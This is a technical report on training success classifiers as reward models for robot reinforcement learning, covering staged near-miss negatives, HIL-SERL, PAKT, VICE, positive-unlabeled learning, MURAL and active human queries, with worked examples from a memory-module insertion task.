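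The work begins with a written list of the task's conditions and at least one way to fail each of them. For the memory module, it might look like this:

| Condition | Near miss to stage | What to keep as in a success |
|---|---|---|
| The module is in the right slot | Module fully seated in the neighboring slot | Depth, tilt and grip |
| It is all the way down | Module level but 1–2 mm too high | Slot, tilt and grip |
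| Both ends are seated | One end down and the other raised | Slot and gripper height |
| The module has moved down with the gripper | Module pushed up between the fingers | Slot and gripper height |

The operator then stages each state by teleoperation (steering the arm remotely). Luo and colleagues use a SpaceMouse, a knob that a person can push and twist in every direction. One advantage of driving the robot into the failure, rather than placing the module by hand, is that the cameras record the failure with the arm in a position that the policy could also reach.

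The operator should hold the arm in each near-miss state for a few seconds, because ordinary insertions yield few images of these states. Ten insertions of ten seconds each, recorded at ten frames a second, yield about 1,000 images. If the module is partly inserted for half a second each time, only 50 of those images show that state, and most of the rest show the approach. RLinf recommends moving the arm slowly to get more varied failures, and making small movements around the target pose to get more varied successes.

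The operator can label images while recording them. In Luo and colleagues' setup, the operator clicks a button on the SpaceMouse when the robot has completed the task, and the software marks those images as successes and all others as failures. In *PAKT*, frames recorded while the operator holds down a button are positives, and the rest are negatives. This is fast, but the labels of the frames that are hardest to judge depend on when the operator presses the button.

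A short calculation shows what a slow finger costs. If a positives and b negatives look the same to the network, the cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when the network returns

p = a/(a + b).

Suppose the operator records 200 correctly labeled success frames across ten insertions, but presses the button 0.4 seconds late each time. At ten frames a second, that puts 40 frames of a seated module among the negatives. If these frames look like the other successes, the best value of p for a seated module is 200/240, or 0.83, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.85 would reject it. Pressing too early labels the last moments before seating as successes. This is worse because false positives tend to do more harm than false negatives, so the operator can press slightly late on purpose and delete the frames on either side of the press afterwards.

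Some frames remain doubtful even when the operator has plenty of time to look at them. If the state is staged, the operator can often run a better test, such as pushing on the module to see whether it goes down any further. If the answer is still unclear, the frame can stay out of the training set. RLinf's *Reward Model Guide* describes a similar option for a vision-language reward model, in which the software cuts recordings into windows of five frames and marks each window as positive, negative or unclear. The engineer shouldn't discard too many frames, though, because each one left out near the boundary widens the gap in which the classifier can place its cut-off.

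The project behind Luo and colleagues' system recommends collecting two to three times as many negatives as positives, enough to cover all the failure modes. RLinf recommends three failures for every success. Pictures of a parked arm raise this ratio, but they change neither a nor b in the formula for images that look like a seated module. For the same reason, an engineer who has too many failures should discard the easy ones first. Reducing 1,500 failures to 600 at random would cut 150 near misses to about 60.

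After training, the operator can drive the arm again and watch the classifier's output. RLinf supports this before any reinforcement learning begins. If the classifier accepts a failure, the operator has found a hard negative and can record more images of it from slightly different positions. Each batch should include some successes recorded under the same conditions, or the new images may introduce a new feature that correlates with the label, as the lamp did.

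### The recipes in HIL-SERL and PAKT

Many engineers now follow the procedure from HIL-SERL, the system Luo and colleagues used to train their memory policy in 2024. According to the HIL-SERL project page, the operator first collects positives and negatives and trains the classifier, then records demonstrations, and then starts reinforcement learning.

For each classifier, Luo and colleagues typically collect about 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, which they say takes around five minutes. These examples are frames from roughly ten runs, so the negatives cover far fewer than 1,000 different failures. The classifier is small. It uses ResNet-10, an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs, to turn each picture into a list of features, and a two-layer network to convert those into a success probability. Training takes only 100 iterations, so retraining after a correction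 is quick.

Luo and colleagues report that the classifiers generally reach more than 95% accuracy on evaluation data, with 97% for the memory module and 95% to 99% for the other tasks. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because a classifier that labeled everything a failure would already score 83% on a test set with the same five-to-one mix. Also, an error rate of 3% on 1,200 images means 36 errors, which could all fall among the 50 or so frames of a partly inserted module.

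After the first batch, the researchers collect extra examples where the classifier produces false positives or false negatives. They did this for the memory task, but they don't report how many examples they added or how much accuracy improved.

*PAKT*, which Lars Johannsmeier and Yashraj Narang of NVIDIA published in September 2026, adapts this recipe and gives near misses a more explicit role. Its four tasks are inserting a peg, inserting a memory module and two assembly steps from electronics manufacturing. For each one, the researchers trained a separate classifier on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives. They deliberately included failures that look like success:

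- incomplete insertion
- asymmetric seating, with one side lower than the other
- contact at the wrong slot, for the memory module
- other small misalignments close to the goal

Johannsmeier and Narang call these examples hard negatives, but they are near misses in this report's terms, since no classifier had scored them yet.

*PAKT* uses nearly the same classifier design as HIL-SERL and also trains the classifier for 100 iterations. It sets the threshold at 0.85 and freezes the classifier while the policy learns. The same image therefore gets the same reward throughout training, which makes the policy's progress easier to interpret. Freezing the classifier also makes the choice of negatives more important, because if the operator forgot to stage a near miss, that omission stays uncorrected for the whole run.

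Collecting so few images for one task is quick, but the effort grows with the number of tasks. *DenseReward* (2026), which covers reward models for robot manipulation more broadly, describes collecting failed attempts as laborious. A team that trains one model for hundreds of tasks can't easily list and stage every failure by hand.

### Whether anyone has tested the negatives separately

Johannsmeier and Narang write that hard negatives reduce false positives during training and make the reward considerably more reliable. That is plausible and agrees with the linear example, but they didn't measure it, which would have required training a second classifier without these examples and comparing the two. Their experiments instead compare robot controllers and ways of guiding the arm. On the memory task, the average success rate over five training runs was 88% for their HIL-SERL baseline, 99%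 with the new controller, and 98% with the new controller and guidance by hand. The negatives weren't what changed between these setups, so the results don't show how much the negatives help.

Luo and colleagues removed some parts of their system to test their effect, but they didn't remove the negatives. On the memory task, the policy succeeded in 100% of trials with the full system and 48% without human corrections, even though that version started with ten times as many demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded. The 100% result shows that a classifier built from about 1,200 images, plus an unknown number of extra ones, can be good enough to train a reliable policy, but it doesn't show whether the near misses were necessary. The human corrections may have kept the policy away from some of the classifier's false positives, in which case a weaker set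 of negatives might have worked too.

In the closest thing to a removal test so far, Schroeder and colleagues took real failed and clumsy attempts out of SOLE-R1's training data, and reward hacking increased. However, they removed a broad mix of failures, not near misses in particular. A direct test for the memory task would keep the number of negatives fixed, replace the near misses with pictures of the arm farther from the slot, and train a policy with each classifier. A person would then have to check the finished insertions, because scoring them with the classifier would count its false positives as successes.

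## Using the policy's own states as negatives

Staged negatives cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and freezing the classifier leaves any gaps in place for the whole run. The policy can help fill them, because when it exploits the classifier it produces images of failures that the classifier wrongly accepts. Variational inverse control with events (VICE), a 2018 method by Fu and colleagues, uses this by adding the policy's states to the training set as negatives and updating the classifier while the policy learns.

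### How a near miss becomes a negative

The engineer supplies examples of success and no failures. VICE then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Draw some success examples, labeled 1, and some of the recorded policy states, labeled 0.
3. Update the classifier on both with the cross-entropy loss.
4. Update the policy, using the new classifier's output as the reward.

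Suppose the classifier gives a half-inserted memory module a success probability of 0.9. The policy ends more and more attempts there, so half-inserted modules make up a growing share of the negatives. Training on each one lowers the score, and the update is large because 0.9 is far from the negative label of 0. After enough updates the state earns little reward, and training steers the policy toward other behavior without anyone having to notice or label the failure.

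The same process also provides negatives from unfamiliar states, which staged near misses may not cover. In the loose-cable example, no training image contained a cable, so training never changed the weight w₂. Once the policy starts getting rewards for images with a cable across the view, VICE includes such images in its negatives, and training lowers w₂.

Fu and colleagues tested VICE in simulation against a classifier that they trained only once, with states from a random policy as its negatives. They also trained policies on the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs:

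| Task | Success examples | Classifier with random negatives | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a goal | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder with a robot arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant made little progress with the ordinary classifier because the goal was 3 m away. On the ant and pushing tasks, VICE did even better than the true signal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to VICE's reward, which guides the policy before it reaches the goal. In the maze, results varied so much between runs that the gap between VICE and the classifier is only weak evidence of a real difference.

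Random negatives make this an easy comparison for VICE, because random movement produces few near misses. The comparison doesn't show whether VICE would do better than a classifier trained on carefully staged negatives.

### What the discriminator recovers

Fu and colleagues call their classifier a discriminator. In its original form, it judges a state s together with an action a:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) ).

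Here π(a|s) is the current policy's probability density for action a in state s. The algorithm can compute this term from the policy, so the network only has to learn f. When training converges, f recovers log p(success | s, a), which serves as the reward.

The π(a|s) term lets D fall without changing f. Suppose f = 0, which corresponds to a success probability of 1. If the policy seldom takes the action and π(a|s) = 0.1, then D = 0.91. If the policy has come to favor the action and π(a|s) = 10 (a density can exceed 1), then D = 0.09. The low value correctly indicates that the example probably came from the policy, but the estimate of success hasn't changed.

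Fu and colleagues train the policy on

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The second term rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so it doesn't settle too early on one way of moving.

### Drawing negatives from the replay buffer

The original VICE algorithm is on-policy, so each update uses only states from the current policy. Singh and colleagues judged this impractical on a real robot because it requires millions of samples. They also wrote that VICE usually needs around 50,000 goal examples when the observations are images. Their 2019 version is off-policy. It keeps past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it many times.

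This required two shortcuts. Older policies produced many of the stored negatives, so in principle the algorithm should weight them to correct for this. Singh and colleagues left the weights out, as earlier work on similar methods had done successfully. Second, the discriminator needs an action as well as an image, but a goal image of a seated module comes without one, so the algorithm draws an action from the current policy.

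The off-policy version computes f from the image alone and uses f(s) directly as the reward. It recomputes this reward whenever it trains on a stored step, so if the classifier accepted half-inserted modules for the first hour, the steps from that hour receive lower rewards once the classifier has learned to reject them.

The buffer should also help prevent the policy from returning to an old exploit, because it still holds half-inserted modules after the policy has switched to other behavior. However, it slows the classifier's response to new exploits. If 500 of 20,000 stored states show a newly discovered tilted module, a batch with 128 negatives contains about three of them.

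In simulation, with ten goal images per task, off-policy VICE learned to push a mug onto a coaster in all five runs, while an ordinary classifier succeeded in only some. On a harder door-opening task, VICE succeeded in some runs and the ordinary classifier in only one. On a real arm, VICE alone draped a cloth in all ten trials but never got the mug onto its coaster.

### When real successes become negatives

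VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, including the successful ones. This hardly matters early in training. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and the robot spends half of that attempt with the module seated, only 2.5% of the negatives are mislabeled. That share rises to 50% once every attempt succeeds.

A simplified classifier that looks only at the state shows the effect on the scores. Let p now stand for the density of a state among the success examples, and q for its density among the policy's states. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the average loss at that state is proportional to

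−[ p log D + q log(1 − D) ],

which is lowest at

D = p/(p + q).

This is the a/(a + b) formula for images that carry both labels, with densities in place of counts. At a successful state, D is 0.5 if the policy's density equals the examples' density, and 0.09 if the policy's density is ten times the examples'.

In this ideal case, a near miss that never appears among the examples has p = 0 and therefore D = 0, so it still ranks below every success. A fixed threshold is more of a problem. *PAKT* uses a threshold of 0.85, which a state passes only if it is less than about 0.18 times as dense among the policy's states as among the examples, so a policy that keeps succeeding in the same way would soon lose its reward.

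For example, suppose the goal images are spread evenly over twenty gripper heights, but the policy has learned one reliable grip. It ends every attempt at the same height and spends half its time there, so for that height p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and D = 0.09. The other nineteen heights, which the policy never visits, have D = 1. The classifier therefore rewards the policy for changing its grip, although its current grip works. A network that ignored gripper height would do better, because it would treat all seated modules as one state, with p = 1, q = 0.5 and D = 0.67.

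A real network can lower its training loss by using any difference between the engineer's success examples and the successful states the policy reaches. If the engineer took the goal images with a lamp on and the policy trains with it off, the lighting alone separates the two sets perfectly. The network can also lower its loss by memorizing the goal images.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2020) measured this effect in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL labels policy states as failures, as VICE does, but takes its positives from complete expert demonstrations. As a simulated arm learned to lift an object, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer unseen ones, even though these were just as successful.

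### Treating policy states as unlabeled

Xu and Denil's remedy is to stop calling the policy's states failures. They treat them as an unlabeled mixture in which a share η are successes, and estimate the loss on the failures by subtraction. Write L₁ for the average loss when the label is "success" and L₀ for the average loss when it is "failure". The total loss is

η L₁(examples) + [ L₀(policy states) − η L₀(examples) ].

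Suppose 30% of the policy's states are successes, and the classifier gives every success a score of 0.9 and every failure 0.1. If every state is labeled "failure", the loss is 2.30 on each success and 0.105 on each failure, so the average over all policy states is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.76. Subtracting the successes' contribution, 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69, which is computed from the success examples, leaves 0.07 from the real failures.

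In the simplified state-only case, the best score changes from p/(p + q) to ηp/q. If half the policy's states show a seated module and the network ignores gripper height, then η = 0.5, p = 1 and q = 0.5. The score for a seated module rises from 0.67 to 1.

The correction assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the policy's successes. If the network distinguishes the twenty heights, the height the policy uses gets 0.5 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.05, slightly worse than before. The network therefore still has to ignore irrelevant differences, even when the goal images are varied.

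The bracketed term estimates a loss, so it should never fall below zero, but a large network can push it there by memorizing the examples. When the term falls below zero by more than a small allowance, the algorithm reverses direction to raise it.

Xu and Denil tested the method in simulation, with 50 demonstrations for lifting a banana-shaped object and 200 for stacking one cube on another. On the lifting task, it came close to the expert's performance and learned much faster than GAIL. On the stacking task, its peak performance was much higher than GAIL's but below the expert's. The method's discriminator accepted all the unseen expert demonstrations and almost none of the known failures.

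These results depend on η, which the engineer has to guess. For lifting, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the discriminator reject everything, and higher values made it accept everything. The right value also rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. They report that some overfitting remained and that performance on both arm tasks eventually leveled off and declined.

The same idea can protect a reward model already trained on labeled recordings. The discriminator's positives are all the states in those recordings, including failures, and it learns which states resemble them. The policy receives the model's reward only where the discriminator's score is above 0.5. In one run without this check, the arm dropped the object and still earned a high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. With the check, the reward disappeared as soon as the gripper left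 the view. The check wouldn't block the reward for a half-inserted module that looks like the recordings, so the reward model would still need near misses among its own negatives.

### Softening an overconfident classifier

VICE can also fail when its classifier separates the goal images from everything else too sharply. Every state on the way to the goal then scores close to 0, so the scores give the policy too little guidance about which states are nearer. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with conditional normalized maximum likelihood.

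To score a state, the method trains the classifier twice, once with that state added as a success and once with it added as a failure. Each classifier gives a probability for the label that was added in its training. The score is the first classifier's probability divided by the sum of both. A state unlike anything in the data scores about 0.5, because the classifier can easily fit either label. If the data already contain many similar failures, adding one success changes the classifier little and the score stays low.

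When every state is separate and the classifier can't generalize between them, the result is a simple count. For a state that appears g times among the examples and n times among the policy's visits, an ordinary classifier returns g/(n + g). Li and colleagues' method returns

(g + 1)/(n + g + 2).

| Policy visits | Ordinary score, state in 10 examples | MURAL score, state in 10 examples | Ordinary score, state in no example | MURAL score, state in no example |
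|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 |

The benefit, shown in the last column, is that unfamiliar states start with a substantial score that shrinks with each visit, which draws the policy to states it hasn't tried. But the method does almost nothing for mislabeled successes. After 100 visits, a successful state scores 0.10, while an unvisited near miss scores 0.5, so in this simplified case the reward would lead the policy away from a real success.

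Li and colleagues found that training two classifiers for every score took 15 to 21 seconds. To shorten this, they train a network in advance so that a single training step for each label approximates the result well. Each score then takes about 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.0004 for an ordinary classifier.

The team tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, including mazes, three arm tasks and a robotic hand. MURAL learned more efficiently than VICE, which in one case got stuck near the goal but on the wrong side of an obstacle. The classifiers in these tests received positions and other measurements instead of images, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well from camera images of a memory slot.

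Mixup, which blends training images and their labels, softens the boundary with less effort. Singh and colleagues draw the blending weight evenly between 0 and 1. For a blend that is 70% success, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7, so the network can't gain by pushing every score to an extreme. In their simulations, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug.

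Blending doesn't correct any labels. If a goal image and a policy state both show a seated module, their blend also shows one, but its label is between success and failure. A smoother boundary may also raise the score of a half-inserted module. That helps a policy still looking for the slot, but it narrows the gap between the scores of a near miss and a success.

### Filtering out probable successes

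Lin and colleagues avoid false positives by not using a classifier. Their indicator reward is positive only if the robot's observation exactly matches the goal image. Two camera images are almost never identical, so the robot would normally receive no reward. The algorithm therefore takes a recorded step and replaces its goal with the image the robot reached, which makes the step a success.

The first of the two additions, called balancing, replaces the goal with the next image 45% of the time, which gives a positive reward, and with a later image from the same attempt another 45% of the time. It keeps the original goal for the remaining 10%. Positive rewards then make up about 45% of the training data.

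The second addition, filtering, deals with mislabeled successes. An image that differs from the goal by a few pixels may show a finished task, but the indicator reward counts it as a failure. The algorithm therefore discards a step with a negative reward if the policy's value estimate for it is very high. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the highest possible value is 50. A step with a negative reward can be worth at most 48, so the algorithm discards any such step with an estimate above 49.

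The remaining false negatives can delay success by only a limited number of steps. If the quickest route to any successful state takes t steps, and moving between any two successful states takes at most d, the best policy under the indicator reward takes at most t + d steps. With t = 40 and d = 5, that is at most 12.5% longer than the quickest route.

In simulation, the method nearly matched a policy trained with the true reward. Among the methods without that reward, only this one learned to push a rope into a target shape reasonably well. On a real arm that had to reach a target position, it again performed similarly to a policy trained with the true reward, while the version without balancing and filtering eventually diverged. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment only twice.

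An engineer could try the same filter with VICE by leaving high-scoring policy states out of the negatives. Xu and Denil note that Bahdanau and colleagues did this with an earlier adversarial reward model. But the filter is safer in Lin and colleagues' setting, because their reward has no false positives to inflate the value estimates. With VICE, the high-scoring states include both real successes and the near misses that the policy is exploiting, so leaving them all out would discard the hard negatives that VICE is designed to collect.

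### What current robot systems do

The software package *SERL* lets an engineer choose among a hand-written reward, a classifier trained on labeled examples, and VICE. Luo and colleagues present VICE as the option that needs no negatives from the user and counters the policy's exploitation of the classifier. SERL's successor, HIL-SERL, and the later *PAKT* instead train the classifier before reinforcement learning begins, and *PAKT* then freezes it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts VICE's continual updates with the examples that people add to correct HIL-SERL's classifier.

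Mislabeled successes may be one reason to prefer the frozen approach. HIL-SERL and *PAKT* start with human demonstrations, so successes become common early, and both use a thresholded reward. Under those conditions, VICE would soon mislabel many successes, and its scores for real successes could fall below the threshold.

A classifier that changes during training is also harder to reuse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a way to correct a faulty reward function during training, and tests whether new policies can learn from the repaired version. In simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar management and a pandemic, the new policies did nearly as well as possible. But in the blood-sugar task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than the original repair had. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number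 of steps as the repair used. Reuse is a greater concern for a VICE classifier, because its scores also depend on how often the old policy visited each state.

Some newer work trains on the policy's states without labeling them all as failures. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a reward model on recordings of a robot policy's successful and failed attempts. The model learns to predict whether an attempt will eventually succeed. For moments before the end of an attempt, the training target comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. Each recording includes the attempt's outcome, so a successful insertion remains a positive example however often the policy repeats it.

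*CriticHack* describes a way to repair the reward without adding negatives. The visual reward model in its experiments gave credit for moving the wrong object, so after each simulated attempt the researchers returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, then rendered the images again and scored those. In a stacking task where the original reward had encouraged wrong-object stacks, three training runs with the new reward ended with no such stacks, and task success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair depends on a simulator because resetting part of a real scene after every attempt would take considerable work. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, failed on a drawer-opening task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward.

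## Asking a person about the states the classifier accepts

VICE needs no failure labels from a person, but it labels both near misses and real successes in the policy's experience as failures, so it can't distinguish them. A person can tell them apart but can't label every state in a training run. Singh and colleagues therefore proposed reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), in the same 2019 paper as their off-policy version of VICE. In each active query, the algorithm selects one state and asks a person to label it. On a real robot, RAQ makes a few dozen queries per run, choosing the states that the classifier scores highest.

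### How RAQ chooses a state

The engineer first trains a classifier on a set of labeled images, and its log p becomes the reward. RAQ then repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy for a fixed number of time steps, for example 250.
2. Find the state with the highest success probability among those the robot has visited since the last query.
3. Show its image to a person and ask whether the task is complete.
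4. Add the image to the classifier's training set, labeled 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged set.

In symbols, the algorithm asks about step

k = arg max log p(success | sₜ),

where t runs over the steps since the last query. Training stops when the policy has converged or the budget of steps or queries runs out.

A common alternative in active learning is to ask about the state on which the classifier is least certain. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

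H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5. The two rules can pick very different states. Suppose the robot with the memory module has visited these three since the last query:

| State | p | Entropy | Reward, log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module held above the board | 0.01 | 0.06 | −4.61 |
| Loose cable hiding the slot | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Module halfway into the slot | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

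The entropy rule selects the cable to ask a person about, while RAQ selects the half-inserted module. The classifier is confident but wrong about the module, and the policy gets the most reward in that state.

Singh and colleagues found that the entropy rule didn't work well, although they give no figures. They argue that the classifier has to avoid false positives rather than be accurate everywhere, and only states it accepts can be false positives. The policy is also trained to reach high-scoring states, so it will exploit these errors. In most tasks, failures are also much easier to obtain than successes, so many queries about uncertain states would only produce another ordinary failure.

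However, RAQ rarely finds false negatives. If the classifier scores an image of a fully seated module at 0.3 because of an odd reflection, the person won't see that image as long as some other state scores higher.

### One query on a half-inserted module

In the example, the person looks at the half-inserted module and answers "no". The image enters the training set as a hard negative and strongly influences the next round of classifier training. If that round lowers the score to 0.10, the reward for the state falls from −0.05 to −2.30 per step.

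Like off-policy VICE, RAQ recomputes the rewards of stored steps, so earlier visits to the half-inserted state lose their high reward too. The policy changes only with further training, because its value estimates still reflect the old, higher rewards.

RAQ can use either answer. If the picture had shown a seated module, the person would have answered "yes", and the classifier would have gained a positive example from the robot's own experience.

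Singh and colleagues also combined the queries with VICE in a method called VICE-RAQ. It selects states in the same way and adds those that get a "yes" to the goal images as positives. It ignores "no" answers because VICE already uses every visited state as a negative.

### Results on a real arm

The researchers compared four methods on a Sawyer arm: a plain classifier that stayed fixed, RAQ, VICE and VICE-RAQ. The policy saw only camera images of 84 × 84 pixels, without the arm's joint angles or the gripper's position. In the first task, the robot had to push a mug until it stood completely on a coaster, starting from varying positions. The other two were the cloth and bookshelf tasks described earlier, and the cloth had to end up free of wrinkles. Each task came with 80 goal images. The table gives the success rate of each trained policy over ten trials:

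| | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Queries, for RAQ and VICE-RAQ | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Queries as a share of steps | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Plain classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VICE-RAQ was the only method that learned all three tasks. The zeros for the plain classifier are harder to interpret, because they depend on the failures in its training set. The plain classifier and RAQ start from images labeled as successes or failures, but Singh and colleagues don't report how many failures there were or where they came from. They say that the amount of exploitation depends strongly on how the engineer supplies the negatives. We therefore can't infer from the comparison how a plain classifier trained with carefully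 staged near misses would have done.

Results from ten trials can also vary a lot by chance. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. For the mug, VICE-RAQ succeeded ten times and RAQ six times. If the two policies were equally good, one of them would have all four failures about 9% of the time.

The trials also test only one trained policy, and a second training run with the same method might produce a better or worse one. The paper reports no repeated training runs on the real arm.

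### Results in simulation

The simulated experiments help with this problem because the researchers ran every method five times on each task. They simulated the same arm and used 48 × 48 pixel images, with only ten goal images per task. In one task, the arm again had to push a mug onto a coaster, and a run succeeded if the mug ended within 3 cm of the goal. In another, it had to hook a cabinet door and open it to 45 degrees. In the last, it had to pick up a tennis ball and hold it at a spot 20 cm above the table.

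The comparison included a policy trained on the true success signal:

| Method | Mug | Door | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success signal | Some runs succeed | One run succeeds | Most runs fail |
| Plain classifier | Some runs succeed | One run succeeds | Most runs fail |
| RAQ | Some runs succeed | Some runs succeed | Slightly worse than VICE |
| VICE | All runs succeed | Some runs succeed | Well below VICE-RAQ |
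| VICE-RAQ | All runs succeed | Nearly 100% success in every run | Best result |

The door task gives the clearest evidence that queries help, since adding them to VICE turned mixed results into consistent success. The real-arm results call for some caution, because VICE alone learned the simulated mug task in all five runs with ten goal images, yet scored 0% on the real arm with 80. The real task may have been harder for VICE, or its one training run there may have been unlucky.

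The true success signal has no false positives, but it did poorly because it gives no guidance before the first success. A method can therefore beat it by guiding the robot toward the goal, even without reducing exploitation of the classifier.

### What the "yes" and "no" answers contributed

VICE-RAQ discards the "no" answers, so its gain over VICE can't come from hard negatives. With queries, success rates on the real arm rose from 0% to 100% for the mug and from 60% to 100% for the book, and the queries added only confirmed successes to the classifier's training data. *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations* (2024), a later paper on learning from success examples, also describes VICE-RAQ's queries as a way to generate extra success examples.

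Singh explains in his account of the work that the queries were combined with VICE to reduce the number of positives it needs to begin with. In the real-arm runs, the queries could add at most 25 positives for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book to the original 80. The actual numbers were probably lower, but the researchers don't report how many answers were "yes".

A few confirmed successes can matter because they show the lighting, camera view and grip that the robot encounters when it runs its policy. This makes VICE less likely to reject real successes because of those details.

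In the earlier example with twenty gripper heights, a seated module at the policy's usual height scored 0.09. Suppose the 80 goal images include four at each height. If 20 queries return "yes" at the usual height, 24 of the 100 positives show that height, and its share of the positives, p, rises from 0.05 to 0.24. Its share of the policy's states, q, is still 0.5, so the score p/(p + q) rises to 0.32. With 75 such answers, the score would reach about 0.50. The queries offset part of the penalty that VICE places on real successes. They can't remove it, because the same successes stay in the replay buffer as negatives, and the score would be only 0.67 even if every positive showed that height.

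RAQ is different because it adds both "yes" and "no" answers. Compared with the plain classifier, it raised success from 0% to 60% for the mug and from 0% to 100% for the cloth, but it didn't help with the book. The improvement may come partly from hard negatives and partly from new positives. Separating the two effects would have required training one version with only the "no" answers added and another with only the "yes" answers added.

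Results on the book task suggest that a few dozen labels may not be enough on their own. RAQ made 75 queries and failed every trial, while VICE succeeded in 60% of trials without any queries. Singh and colleagues attribute VICE-RAQ's result on this task to combining query labels with negatives from all visited states.

VICE-RAQ might still benefit from using the answers it discards. A rejected image is already in the replay buffer, but if the buffer holds 6,000 states and each batch contains 128 of them, the image appears in only about one of every 47 batches. An engineer could keep the rejected images in a separate list and include a few in every batch, so that the classifier trains on a newly found exploit more often. Singh and colleagues didn't test this.

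### What the queries can miss

RAQ selects the highest-scoring state since the last query for a person to label, but the policy may be exploiting a different state. Suppose the policy sometimes seats the module, which scores 0.99, and sometimes stops halfway, which scores 0.95. As long as the policy seats the module at least once between queries, RAQ selects a seated module and the person labels it a success. The half-inserted module earns almost the same reward, but RAQ doesn't select it until the policy stops seating the module.

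An engineer could instead pick each query at random from the states above a threshold. If 30% of the accepted states were half-inserted, five random queries would include at least one of them about 83% of the time. However, some queries would go to states with less influence on the policy, and the 2019 experiments don't show how the two rules compare.

Repeated questions are another problem. The rule excludes states that already have a label, but not the next frame, which looks almost the same. After a "yes", seated modules keep their high scores, so the next query may well show another seated module in the same grip. After a "no", the classifier may memorize the rejected image without lowering the scores of similar images. As a result, 25 answers may contain much less information than 25 different examples. One remedy would be to skip images that closely resemble labeled ones.

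The interval between queries is also a compromise between the number of queries and the time the policy spends training on the classifier's remaining errors. Singh and colleagues chose it from the expected length of training and the number of queries they could make. On the real arm, the queries came about 3.6 minutes apart for the mug, 4.8 for the cloth and 2.4 for the book. If the classifier accepts five unrelated kinds of failure, RAQ needs at least five queries to find them all, or about 18 minutes at the mug task's rate.

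In simulation, the interval between queries ranged from 1,000 steps for the ball to 25,000 for the mug. The example settings in the code from Singh and colleagues give about 30 queries for a full run of the door task. The learning curves for the ball extend to 800,000 steps, which would mean about 800 queries. A simulator can answer these automatically, but they would be a considerable burden for a person. Singh and colleagues describe even 50 queries per run as "non-trivial" and suggest that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty could reduce the number.

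Finally, the answer may be wrong. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which uses human feedback to improve an existing robot policy, gives the example of inserting a plug. The camera may not show that the plug is only partly in, but a person beside the robot can judge this accurately. The system therefore treats the person's labels as the ground truth for task completion.

RAQ makes this kind of inspection difficult because it selects a state from the past few minutes. By the time the question appears, the robot has left that state, and the person has only the image. For the memory task, the software could save a sharper photograph from a second camera with each state. This would improve the person's answers, but the classifier would also need that view to learn the distinction.

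A mistaken "yes" probably does more harm in RAQ than in VICE-RAQ. In RAQ, the half-inserted module becomes a positive and there may be no similar negative to offset it, whereas VICE-RAQ still counts the policy's visits to that state as negatives. If the mislabeled image is one of 100 positives and half-inserted modules make up 30% of the policy's states, the simplified score in VICE-RAQ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.30), or about 0.03.

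Telling people what to look at may also improve their answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied queries that ask a person for a preference. Their method identifies the features that the person's earlier teaching left unclear, directs queries at those features and tells the person what to pay attention to. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more. They didn't test success labels, but a RAQ query could ask the person to check whether both ends of the module are down.

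### Letting the operator volunteer the label

Newer systems often already have an operator watching the robot to take over when it gets into trouble. The operator can also correct the classifier without waiting for a query. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* by Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), the operator does this with a foot pedal, and the system retrains the classifier whenever the operator corrects a false positive or false negative. They introduced this because a classifier with up to 95% precision after its initial training could still make many errors once the robot began to learn.

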